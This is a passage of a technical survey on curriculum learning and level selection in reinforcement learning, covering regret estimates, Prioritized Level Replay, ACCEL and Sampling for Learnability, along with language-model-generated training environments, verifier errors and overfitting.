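The curriculum helped Dreamer-v3 even though it left little time for the full task. In the last stage, the full task was one of five kinds of episode. If all five took about equally long, the agent practised the full task for about 80,000 steps, compared with 2 million for the agent without a curriculum. However, only one agent of each type was trained, and another training run might have given a different result.

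To make such a curriculum, the designer has to know what makes the task hard. Distance was an obvious measure of difficulty here, but many tasks have no single measure. The schedule also moved the agent on after 400,000 steps, whether or not it had learned the current stage. A program can instead choose levels based on the agent's results, even from thousands that nobody has sorted by difficulty.

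### Domain randomization

The simplest automatic method, domain randomization, draws every training level at random from the generator, regardless of how the agent is doing. Its main advantage is speed. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) timed several methods on the same mazes. Domain randomization took about 12 hours for 20,000 policy updates, while Prioritized Level Replay took 32 hours and ACCEL took 27 (both methods are explained below).

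Domain randomization fails when useful levels are rare. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2026) paired Minigrid levels with instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". They drew the two separately, so an instruction might ask for a red door in a level with no doors, and only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Agents trained with domain randomization solved almost none of the test problems, while agents trained with versions of the other two methods solved far more.

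### Regret and how to estimate it

To find more useful levels, many methods look for high regret:

regret = best achievable score on the level − agent's score on it

The table shows three levels under Minigrid's scoring, with made-up averages for the agent.

| Level | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has mastered it | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| The agent usually fails, but a solution exists | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
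| No solution exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that chooses the level with the highest regret picks the second one, where the agent has the most room to improve. If it chose the level with the agent's lowest score, it would pick the impossible one.

Researchers call this approach unsupervised environment design and describe it as a game. A "teacher" program chooses levels with high regret, and the agent tries to reduce its regret. If the teacher and agent reach a point where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, the agent's highest regret on any level is as low as possible. With suitable reward rules, the agent can then pass every solvable level. But Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, note that earlier methods are not guaranteed to reach this point. They proved that a version of their own method converges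 to a locally optimal policy, although they relaxed some of its assumptions in experiments because this worked better.

A more practical difficulty is that the best achievable score is usually unknown. For a small maze, a program can find the shortest route and calculate the score, but this is rarely possible for a walking robot or a long game. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes three estimates.

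PAIRED, an earlier method, trains a second agent on the same levels and uses that agent's score in place of the best possible score. If the second agent scores 0.8 and the first 0.3, the estimated regret is 0.5. When both agents fail, the estimate is zero, even if the level has a solution. In a car-racing test, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent.

The other two estimates use the agent's own predictions. Along with the policy, algorithms such as PPO train a value function, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current position. Positive value loss is the average amount by which results turn out better than predicted, counting any shortfall as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the predictions with the agent's highest score on that level so far:

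MaxMC = average over the episode of (highest score so far − predicted score)

If the agent once scored 0.9 on a level and its predictions now average 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. If it has never passed the level, its highest score is 0, so the estimate is at most about 0. Both estimates therefore tend to give low scores to impossible levels, but also to solvable ones that the agent has never passed.

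### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced a method that keeps a record of past levels and returns to the promising ones. It needs only a generator that can recreate a level from its seed. Each episode has four steps:

1. The program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one.
2. The agent plays the level, and the algorithm uses the episode to update the policy.
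3. The program scores the level by the average size of the errors in the value function's predictions, whether too high or too low.
4. It stores the score and the episode number, then recalculates the chance of replaying each level.

Two things raise a level's chance of replay: a high score and a long time since the agent last played it. Old scores are less reliable because the policy has changed in the meantime. The formula is

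chance of replay = (1 − ρ) × share by score + ρ × share by age

where ρ sets the weight given to age. The program ranks the levels by score and gives the first a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on (a further setting can make these differences larger or smaller). Ranking prevents one extreme score from dominating. The table works through three levels with ρ = 0.1.

| Level | Score | Share by score | Episodes since last played | Share by age | Chance of replay |
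|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 55% | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| B | 0.2 | 27% | 40 | 40% | 29% |
| C | 0.1 | 18% | 50 | 50% | 21% |

Prediction errors are a sensible guide to what the agent can learn. They are small on levels far too hard for the agent, where the value function predicts zero and the agent gets zero, and on levels it has mastered, where it gets roughly the high score predicted. They should be largest on levels the agent has just begun to pass, because its results there are still changing. Selecting levels by prediction error therefore shifts training to harder levels as the agent improves, without anyone having to rate their difficulty.

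On Procgen, the method significantly improved scores on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games. Combined with the leading method of the time, which altered the images the agent saw during training, it raised test scores by more than 76% over standard training.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues later developed robust Prioritized Level Replay, which updates the policy only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new levels, but only so that the program can score them. The researchers also replaced the original score with estimates of regret. The agent learned from fewer episodes but did better on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks. The researchers argue that training on unselected levels favours performance on typical random levels at the expense of the unusual ones where the policy does worst.

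### ACCEL

Prioritized Level Replay can only choose among levels that the generator happens to produce. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, introduced ACCEL, which also edits the levels it has found:

1. The agent plays a new level without training on it, and the program scores it by positive value loss.
2. If the score is high enough, the program stores the level.
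3. The agent trains on a level from the store.
4. The program makes a few random edits to that level, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal.
5. The agent plays the edited level without training, and the program stores it if its score is high enough.

In the maze experiments, ACCEL began with empty rooms. An empty room soon stops being useful, but adding a few walls may make it slightly harder, and the program can then edit the new level again. After many rounds, the store contains complicated mazes that random placement would be unlikely to produce. The method works best when a small edit changes regret only slightly, but not every small edit does. For example, a single hole in the inner wall of the key, door and lava level makes the key unnecessary.

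Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the maze agents on much larger mazes of 51 by 51 tiles. The ACCEL agents solved 53%, compared with 25% for robust Prioritized Level Replay, and agents trained with other methods failed. Successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, which means keeping a wall on the left until the goal appears. This rule solves any maze whose walls are all connected and requires no memory of the route, so a developer who wanted to test memory would need mazes where the rule fails.

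They also trained a simulated two-legged robot and tested it on single obstacles and on mixed courses. The table shows the percentage of episodes solved, averaged over ten training runs. The third method, ALP-GMM, favours settings where the agent's score is changing fastest.

| Test | Prioritized Level Replay (robust) | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4 | 7 | 44 |
| Pits | 20 | 58 | 61 |
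| Rough ground | 23 | 13 | 73 |
| Stairs | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Standard mixed course | 21 | 20 | 65 |
| Extremely difficult mixed courses | 1 | 2 | 12 |

In the isolated tests, ACCEL was barely better than ALP-GMM at pits but far better at stumps and rough ground. It did poorly on stairs, which never appeared in training. No selection method can give an agent practice with an obstacle that neither the generator nor the editor can produce.

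Starting simple mattered more for the robot than for the maze agents. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tried an extreme version in which every new problem had one room, one object and a one-step instruction, so all difficulty came from editing those problems. It did about as well on their 150 hand-designed test problems as versions that started from varied random problems. Some environments have no such simple starting point. Parker-Holder and colleagues give the example of hide-and-seek, where a level that is easy for the agent may need a more complicated design.

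### What the estimates measure

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the usual estimates identify high regret at all. They built JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot navigates to a goal using laser distance readings. Using their best agent trained with Prioritized Level Replay, they collected 2,500 levels, 250 from each of ten bands of pass rate between 0% and 100%, and compared each level's pass rate with its estimated regret.

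If all the levels are solvable and only passing counts, regret is 1 minus the pass rate, so a good estimate should fall as the pass rate rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. Positive value loss was somewhat higher on levels that the agent passed about half the time, but it varied so much that many mastered levels also scored highly. With both methods, the agent therefore spent much of its training on levels it had little left to learn from.

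Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function causes the problem. Its predictions are poor because the robot sees little of its surroundings, and both estimates of regret depend on those predictions. The researchers also tested regret itself by removing the unsolvable levels and choosing the remaining ones with the highest value of 1 − p, where p is the pass rate. This worked well, which suggests that the problem is in the estimates rather than in regret. It worked badly when they kept the unsolvable levels, because those always have the highest value.

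### Choosing levels by p(1 − p)

Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, needs no best score and no predictions. It scores each level by

p × (1 − p)

A level can be scored by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. The first factor is the chance that an attempt will give the agent a success to learn from, and the second is how much room it has to improve. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it is highest on levels the agent passes half the time, where its results are least consistent.

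| Pass rate p | 1 − p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

A level that the agent passes half the time scores about five times as much as one it passes 5% or 95% of the time. Impossible levels score zero, so the program needs no separate test for them. A level that the agent has barely begun to pass gets the same score as one it has almost mastered, although the first may require a skill the agent lacks and the second probably does not.

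By default, the program generates 5,000 random levels and runs the current policy on each for 2,000 steps. It keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, half the training levels come from this set and half are new random levels. The program then discards the set and builds another.

Estimating the pass rate requires repeated attempts, and an estimate from only a few can be misleading. If the true rate is 5%, the agent will fail all of ten attempts about 60% of the time, and the level will then score zero, as an impossible level would. The extra attempts also take time, though Rutherford and colleagues reduced this time with simulators that run many levels in parallel on a graphics processor.

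The comparison tested each agent on the levels where it did worst out of 10,000 random solvable ones. Each agent ran those levels a second time, and only the second result counted, since some of the first failures were bad luck. Sampling for Learnability did better than the existing methods on these worst levels. But in the single-robot version of JaxNav, all methods had similar average pass rates over the full 10,000 levels, and on hand-designed Minigrid mazes most methods did about equally well. A developer who cares mainly about average performance may gain little from selecting levels carefully.

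The score applies directly only to tasks that the agent either passes or fails. Monette and colleagues extended it to tasks with other kinds of results by measuring how much the agent's results vary between attempts at a level. They give less weight to levels where its average result is unusually high or low, because in some environments the agent's results also varied a lot on levels where it did very badly. *Dreaming in Code* (2026) applies the original p(1 − p) score to environments written as code, which the next section discusses.

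### Replies and refinements since 2025

Monette and colleagues also compared p(1 − p) with regret in Minigrid, where a program can calculate the best possible score, and so the true regret. With their selection method, true regret produced better agents than p(1 − p), especially on the hardest solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a more varied collection where they had to estimate regret, p(1 − p) did better. These results support Rutherford's diagnosis and suggest using true regret wherever a program can calculate it.

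Even true regret can stay high on a level from which the agent can learn nothing more. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors, the agent can open only one, and nothing shows which is right. An agent that guesses passes half the time, and its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. Selection by p(1 − p) has the same weakness, because a pass rate of 0.5 gives the highest possible score. If a level stays at the top of the selection for a long time, the developer should check whether passing it depends on information the agent lacks.

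The hardest test for p(1 − p) so far comes from Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), who added a key and a locked door to random mazes in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. The agent can walk around the door in most of these mazes, so the few that require the key are easy to miss. The researchers then tested the agents on hand-designed mazes that all required the key. Prioritized Level Replay did extremely badly with either of the usual estimates, and Sampling for Learnability also did badly.

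Mead and colleagues suggest that a pass rate leaves out too much of what happens during an episode. Their estimate, maximized negative advantage, is based on moments when the agent does worse than it predicted. Suppose the predicted score is 0.1 at the start and rises to 0.6 when the agent picks up the key, but the agent then runs out of time and scores 0. The estimate uses the 0.6 as evidence of what was possible, so it rates the level highly. Positive value loss would instead count the rise from 0.1 to 0.6. Because a value function can overestimate the score on an impossible level, Mead and colleagues set the estimate to zero for any level the agent has never passed.

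With this estimate, Prioritized Level Replay became the best of the methods that rely on random levels. It may have beaten Sampling for Learnability partly because it can keep a rare key level once it finds one, while Sampling for Learnability starts again with new random levels each time.

Mead and colleagues did better still with a trained generator, DEGen, which builds only the part of the maze that the agent is about to see. This lets the generator learn from what the agent does at each step, rather than from a single score at the end. Its advantage grew as they enlarged the training mazes from 13 by 13 tiles to 21 by 21, but training took about four times as long. For a maze this simple, a developer could save time by writing a generator that always puts the door across the only path. A trained generator makes more sense when nobody knows in advance which arrangements will be difficult.

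Li, Li and Varakantham (2025) argue in *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design* that regret measures how much an agent could learn from a level, not how much it does learn. Their method tries to measure learning more directly by keeping a copy of the policy from before each round of training and comparing the two versions on the same level. If the score rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the level's benefit is 0.2. However, the agent may have improved by memorizing the level, so the measure doesn't show whether the practice helped on other levels.

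Cho and colleagues address this by estimating how much practice on one level helps with others. After a round of training, their method, TRACED, checks whether the levels replayed next have become easier, and credits the levels in that round for any improvement. It can't separate the effects of levels trained on together. TRACED also measures how badly a separate network predicts what the agent will see next. After 10,000 updates, its agents solved at least as many test mazes as ACCEL's did after 20,000, in about half the time. Cho and colleagues reported TRACED's results at 10,000 updates because, in longer trial runs of both methods, scores fluctuated after the agents had stopped improving. The size of the advantage may therefore depend on when training stops.

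### What a curriculum's record shows

The record of a hand-made curriculum can help locate a missing skill. If an agent learns the button task from 3 and 9 units away but never from 19, it can press the button and collect the food, but it has trouble with the longer distance. The developer could then add a stage at 14 units. If the agent learns that stage and then the one at 19, the original step was too large. If it stalls again, the button may be too small for the agent to recognize in its image at that distance. The developer could test this by enlarging the button. Since each stage repeats the earlier starting positions, the record also shows whether the agent is forgetting what it learned.

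Adaptive selection can hide evidence of what an agent can't do. Suppose 10% of generated levels have lava across the only path and the agent fails all of them. These levels score zero under p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, and the other methods also tend to give low scores to levels the agent never passes. The program gradually fills the training set with levels that have no lava in the way. The agent keeps improving on those, and nothing in its training scores shows that it can't cross lava.

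The developer should therefore record rejected levels as well as selected ones. For each feature, such as lava or a locked door, the record should show how many levels the generator produced, how many the program selected and how many the agent passed. If the generator produced 500 lava levels and the program selected none, either the agent lacks a skill it needs or the levels are impossible. A route-finding program or a human player can usually show which. If the levels are solvable, the developer can add easier versions, such as lava with a wider gap, until the agent passes some.

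### Why training scores need a fixed test set

An adaptive curriculum also makes training scores hard to interpret, because the levels change along with the agent. A program that selects levels by p(1 − p) favors those the agent passes about half the time. An agent might pass 50% of its training levels early on, when they are nearly empty rooms, and still pass 50% a week later, when they are complicated mazes, even though it has improved a great deal. The score can also rise without any improvement if the program runs out of difficult levels and starts choosing easier ones.

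To measure progress, the developer needs a fixed set of held-out levels that the program never selects or edits. At regular intervals, the agent plays all of them without training. If the pass rate on this set rises from 20% to 60% while the training score stays at 50%, the agent has improved. The developer can also use this set to compare two curricula fairly, since their training scores come from different levels.

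Robust Prioritized Level Replay and Sampling for Learnability both run the agent on new random levels before deciding which to train on. Because the generator stays the same, the average pass rate on those levels can be compared from week to week, which provides a rough substitute for the fixed set without extra runs. However, this average measures rare skills poorly. If only 1% of levels require a key, a batch of 5,000 contains about 50 of them. The pass rate on those 50 has a margin of error of up to 14 points and hardly affects the overall average. For such features, the developer should add isolated levels to the fixed set and report each kind separately.

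## Training environments written by programs and language models

Methods for choosing levels need a generator to produce them. A person can write a maze generator in a few lines of code, but agents built on language models have to train in larger environments, such as a shop's order system or a company's calendar, which take much longer to write by hand. Developers now often use programs and language models to write these environments.

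Suppose a developer wants an agent to practise handling returns for an online shop. Generation starts from a specification of the kind of world to build. The world consists of a database of customers and orders, and tools for looking up an order or issuing a refund. One task might be to refund a broken lamp and leave the rest of the order alone. A verifier compares the database before and after the attempt, and passes the agent if the only change is the lamp's refund. Finally, a filter removes tasks that can't work, such as one that refers to an order missing from the database.

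### A thousand services written as code

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model, which uses GPT-5 to write all of these parts. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, it produced 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks:

1. GPT-5 proposes websites and apps. The program keeps those where users create, change or delete records, drops near-duplicates and limits common types such as online shops.
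2. For each one, GPT-5 writes ten user requests, including any names and numbers the agent will need. These come first because they determine what the world has to support.
3. GPT-5 designs a database for the requests and fills it with sample records. The average database has about 18 tables and 129 records.
4. GPT-5 lists the tools the agent will need and then writes the code for them. An average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code.
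5. For each task, GPT-5 writes code that extracts the relevant changes to the database. A language model reads this evidence along with a record of the agent's actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

The program runs each piece of code as soon as GPT-5 has written it. If the code crashes, GPT-5 receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. This check only catches crashes, so a refund tool that runs without crashing but refunds the wrong amount will pass. The whole process costs less than a dollar per environment.

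Wang and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments. A model made 16 attempts at each task, and the training algorithm, GRPO, reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all 16 attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from the task, as with levels where p(1 − p) is zero.

The researchers then tested their models on three benchmarks that they had not used to build the environments. The model with 8 billion parameters improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, which tests calls to software functions, and from 26.4 to 33.5 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. On MCP-Universe, which uses real online services, it rose from 6.7 to 11.2. Most of the improvement on BFCLv3 came from short tasks. The score rose 27 points on tasks that needed the fewest tool calls, but only 1 point on those that needed the most.

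Training also lowered this model's score for recognizing when no tool was suitable, from 76.4 to 70.8. The reward penalized any reply that was not a correctly formatted tool call, and none of the tasks required the agent to refuse.

### Worlds simulated by a neural network

A language model can also simulate the environment by generating a response to each action. Li and colleagues call this neural synthesis, as opposed to symbolic synthesis, where code determines what happens. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 answer the tool calls for the same tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.5 on BFCLv3, slightly lower than before training. A model simulating a shop can respond as if a refund it already issued had never happened, and every step requires another call to a large model.

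Generating worlds with a neural network is more attractive when they are hard to program. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional games. The company also tested it, and let it practise, in worlds that its Genie 3 model generates from a text description or a picture. These worlds have no database to compare before and after the agent acts, so a model has to judge from the images whether the agent succeeded.

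### Fictional worlds built by rules

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) builds its worlds without a language model. A program invents a population, connects people by family and friendship, and fills in a template to write an article about each person. It then generates questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?", with chains of up to seven steps. For each question, it also writes a formal query and runs it on the list of relationships to find the correct answers.

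The agent sees only the question. It has to search the articles, read the top three results, and search again until it can answer. Its reward is an F1 score, which gives partial credit when the agent finds only some of the right answers or includes wrong ones alongside them.

Kabra and colleagues trained four small language models on about 55,000 of these questions and tested them on six benchmarks that require several searches. Five use real facts from Wikipedia, and the sixth uses invented names. All four models improved on all six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B's average F1 score rose from 25.5 to 48.4 out of 100.

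They also trained the same models on an equal number of questions about real Wikipedia articles. Training on real articles worked better on three benchmarks drawn from the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7, compared with 52.2 after fictional training. On three newer benchmarks, fictional training worked better for both Qwen models.

Memory may explain part of this difference. Two of the newer benchmarks use the same questions, once about real people and places and once with invented names. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8 points higher on the real version. The gap grew to 11 points after training on Wikipedia and disappeared after training on fictional worlds, where remembered facts are useless.

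### Which kinds of difficulty helped

Kabra and colleagues also compared three sets of training questions. The first had only chains of relationships. In the second, half the questions also involved comparing two people, for example by age. In the third, half the questions added several conditions, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is birdwatching, of Alice's parent?" Across the benchmarks, training on chains alone worked at least as well as training on either mixture. Training on comparison questions did improve results on real ones, particularly for Llama-3.2-3B, which had been weak at them.

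The conditions made the agents worse by creating a shortcut. If few people in the fictional world like birdwatching, an agent can paste the whole question into the search box and find the right article at once. It never practises finding Alice's parent first, the skill that real questions require.

Kabra and colleagues conclude that the number of steps matters more for transfer than comparisons or conditions do. However, all three sets contained chains of up to seven steps. The results therefore show that adding comparisons or conditions didn't help overall, but they don't show how much training on seven-step chains helps compared with training on two-step chains. The mixtures also had a smaller share of plain chains, which may account for some of the difference.

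### Aiming new levels at a weakness

Unlike these generators, *EnvGen* (2024) takes account of what the agent gets wrong. It had a language model design training worlds for Crafter, the survival game used for the escape rooms described earlier. When told that the agent was bad at collecting coal, the language model designed a world for practising that, and in the next round it did the same for making stone pickaxes. The agent learned both skills significantly faster than one that trained only in the ordinary game for the same total number of steps.

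In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) let a language model adjust the generator that makes its own training levels. Each level is a puzzle in which the model plans paths for several characters across a grid, avoiding holes and collisions. The generator has three settings for each grid size from 3 by 3 to 10 by 10: that size's share of the 4,000 training levels, the proportion of holes, and how often one character must wait for another. After each round of training, the model receives a count of its failures by grid size and type, and proposes new settings.

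All training levels had two characters, while the tests had three, four or five. The table shows the percentage of valid plans from Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Three characters | Four characters | Five characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Fixed random settings | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Settings proposed by the untrained model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Settings proposed by the model in training | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |

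The untrained model allocated its whole first budget to grids up to 6 by 6. The model in training used every grid size but gave only 5% of the levels to the largest, where it failed too often to learn much. It therefore favored levels it could partly solve over those it failed most.

The method seems sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues added details of the training algorithm and reward, the score with three characters fell from 51.7 to 38.8, below the result for fixed random settings.

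A developer can also modify an environment that already exists. In Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *EnvHarness*, the "harness" is code around the environment rather than around the model. It has three kinds of component, which the researchers illustrate with a household task of putting a clean mug on a desk:

- A Stage changes the starting position, for instance by hiding the mug in a drawer or washing it in advance.
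- A Contract changes what the agent can see or do, for instance by cutting the room's description to two sentences.
- A Chain adds another task, such as heating a potato, which the agent must also complete.

The original verifier still checks the original task, so nobody has to write a new one. A language model reviews the agent's attempts, identifies a possible weakness and writes a Stage or Contract to target it. It keeps the change only if new attempts show that the task is still solvable and gives useful practice. When the researchers specified the weakness as submitting software fixes without testing them, the program wrote a Contract that rejected any submission until the agent had run the tests.

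In most of the experiments, the researchers kept the agent's weights fixed and gave it written advice drawn from its practice attempts. On unfamiliar types of household task, the agent succeeded 70.4% of the time with advice from modified environments and 61.4% with advice from the original ones. The gains on software repair and office questions were only 2.7 and 1.8 points, about as large as the variation between runs. With reinforcement learning, success on familiar household tasks rose from 81.4% to 87.9%, but success on unfamiliar ones was 88.8%, slightly below the 89.6% from ordinary training.

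*Skill2Env* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from five demands that a task can make: understanding the environment, planning, using written procedures, staying consistent over many steps, and recovering from errors. It divides these into 100 difficulty patterns, each with a way to make it harder. One pattern spreads the facts across several files so that no single file contains the answer, and adding files increases the difficulty. Another shows a shortened preview, so the agent must check whether anything is missing before drawing a conclusion.

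The program applies compatible patterns to a downloaded set of instructions for a practical job, such as processing documents. If a test agent scores above 0.7 on the resulting task, the program strengthens the challenges the agent handled well or adds new ones. Among 500 tasks that went through this revision twice, the share on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash earned full marks fell from 48% to 25% after the first round and 15% after the second.

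The researchers then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 1,500 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its average on seven benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 45.0. Some of this gain may come from imitating a stronger model, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash averages 54.4. A fairer test of the harder tasks used 500 attempts from each stage, all by the same model. The average was 40.6 with the original tasks, 42.5 after one round of hardening and 42.9 after two, so the second round added little.

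### What carries over to other environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) study how far training in one environment helps an agent in another. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in five text environments: WebShop (shopping on an imitation website), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making Minecraft items), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI. They first divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. The table shows the 7B model's scores on the hard tasks.

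| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Easy tasks therefore gave most of the benefit of hard ones, presumably because both teach the agent how the environment works. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. Across the two models and five environments, this order beat the reverse order in nine of ten cases and a random mixture in seven, but it was the best of the five training schemes they tried in only five cases.

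Training carried over much less well to other environments. Each row of the next table is the 7B model trained in one environment, and each column is a test.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
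| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The average gain was 41 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. Fifteen of the 20 scores in other environments rose and five fell. The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop. In one recorded example, the untrained model pasted the whole request into the shop's search box, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details.

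The largest loss was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

Training a model in a second environment usually did little harm to its score in the first. In 17 of 20 pairings, that score fell by less than 5 points or did not fall. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA. Gains in environments the model had never trained in were more easily lost. After training on ALFWorld, the model scored 72.9 on BabyAI, but further training on WebShop reduced this to 49.7, well below its score before any training. A developer who adds a training environment should therefore retest the agent in other environments,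 including ones it has never trained in.

These are small models from 2024, and larger ones may transfer more. Still, better scores on new tasks in a generated shop are weak evidence that an agent will cope with a different kind of software.

### Wrong verifiers and impossible tasks

A verifier that passes bad attempts or fails good ones trains the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared three verifiers: a language model that reads the agent's actions, code that checks the database, and the combination described earlier. The table shows benchmark scores for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

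| Verifier in training | BFCLv3, 4B | BFCLv3, 8B | BFCLv3, 14B | τ²-bench, 4B | τ²-bench, 8B | τ²-bench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 15.8 | 26.4 | 36.7 |
| Language model | 51.9 | 55.5 | 65.4 | 15.7 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| Code | 55.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| Both | 64.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 | 22.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 |

The largest model did worse on τ²-bench after training with either of the simpler verifiers than it had before. A verifier that uses only code can fail an agent for a fault in the environment, and a language model that sees only the agent's actions may count a refund as completed when the database shows it was not.

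The combination is also imperfect. When GPT-5.1 judged the same attempts five times, its verdict changed about 9% of the time. Even a perfectly consistent judge could make the same mistake every time.

Impossible tasks are harder to count. Two language models inspected 100 of the Agent World Model environments. One found at least one bug in 74% of the environments and classified 14% of the tasks as impossible because of bugs. The other found bugs in 83% and classified 12% of the tasks as impossible for that reason. Each of the three Qwen3 models failed to solve 24% to 28% of its tasks at any point in training. Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but if the inspection is right, about half of the unsolved tasks may have been impossible.

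Keeping only the tasks that a strong model can solve would remove the impossible ones, but also many of the most useful. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed about 31% of the tasks when each had one attempt, more than twice the estimated share of impossible tasks. It would be better to have a program or a person look for a solution to the tasks that every model fails.

### Different names for the same world

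A library that lends books and a shop that rents tools can have the same database tables and operations under different names. An agent that has learned one has little left to learn from the other, so a collection of 1,000 environments may be much less varied than one would expect from its size.

Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing descriptions and code. They found no duplicated functions across environments and almost no overlap in tool names, but programs with no names in common can still require the same steps.

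Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, propose comparing what the agent experiences instead. They run the same policies in both environments and measure how much the records of observations, actions and feedback differ. If no policy produces a difference, the environments are the same to the agent, even if their code differs. This test identifies exact equivalents but misses environments that differ only in their labels, because "book" and "tool" are different observations. A developer could instead train an agent in the library and test it in the shop. If it does as well there as an agent trained in the shop, the shop adds little.

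Li and colleagues note that researchers can check well whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure diversity, complexity and realism. Results so far don't settle how much variety is enough. Training on only 10 of the Agent World Model environments made the 4-billion-parameter model much worse, while training on 100 helped and 526 helped more. But the articles in *PhantomEnvironments* all come from the same templates, and agents trained on them still improved at searching Wikipedia. A shared template may do little harm if it requires the procedure the agent will need elsewhere.

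### What the author model does not understand

Kabra and colleagues argue that a language model's abilities limit the environments it can write. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as the writer of the environments, every environment in a sample of 100 had bugs, and judges rated the tasks as less feasible.

However, a model can write tasks that it can't reliably solve. When it hides a record for the agent to find, it may already have the location, just as a person can hide a key in a maze without being good at mazes. Even the rule-based generator in *PhantomEnvironments*, which has no understanding of its questions, produces seven-step questions with correct answers.

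The limit is more serious when the author is wrong about the subject. For example, a language model may write a tool that refunds the full price of an item bought at a discount, and a verifier that checks for that amount. The code runs and the verifier's check matches the database, but an agent that correctly refunds the discounted price fails. More attempts and more environments from the same author won't reveal the mistake, but someone who knows how refunds work could find it by reading the verifier.

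## How agents overfit to the levels they train on

An agent overfits when it learns something that earns reward on its training levels but not on others. Researchers usually measure this with the generalization gap, the agent's score on training levels minus its score on held-out levels. If an agent passes 95% of its training levels and 60% of held-out levels from the same generator, the gap is 35 percentage points.

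The gap reveals when an agent has memorized its training levels, because such an agent fails on new ones. But an agent can also learn a rule that holds only on levels the generator can produce, and the gap doesn't detect this kind of overfitting. In the key, door and lava levels, for example, the goal is always in the same corner. An agent that heads for that corner after crossing the lava, without learning to recognize the goal, can pass all 35,672 levels. Its gap is zero, but it fails if someone moves the goal.

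### One level, four levels or a generator

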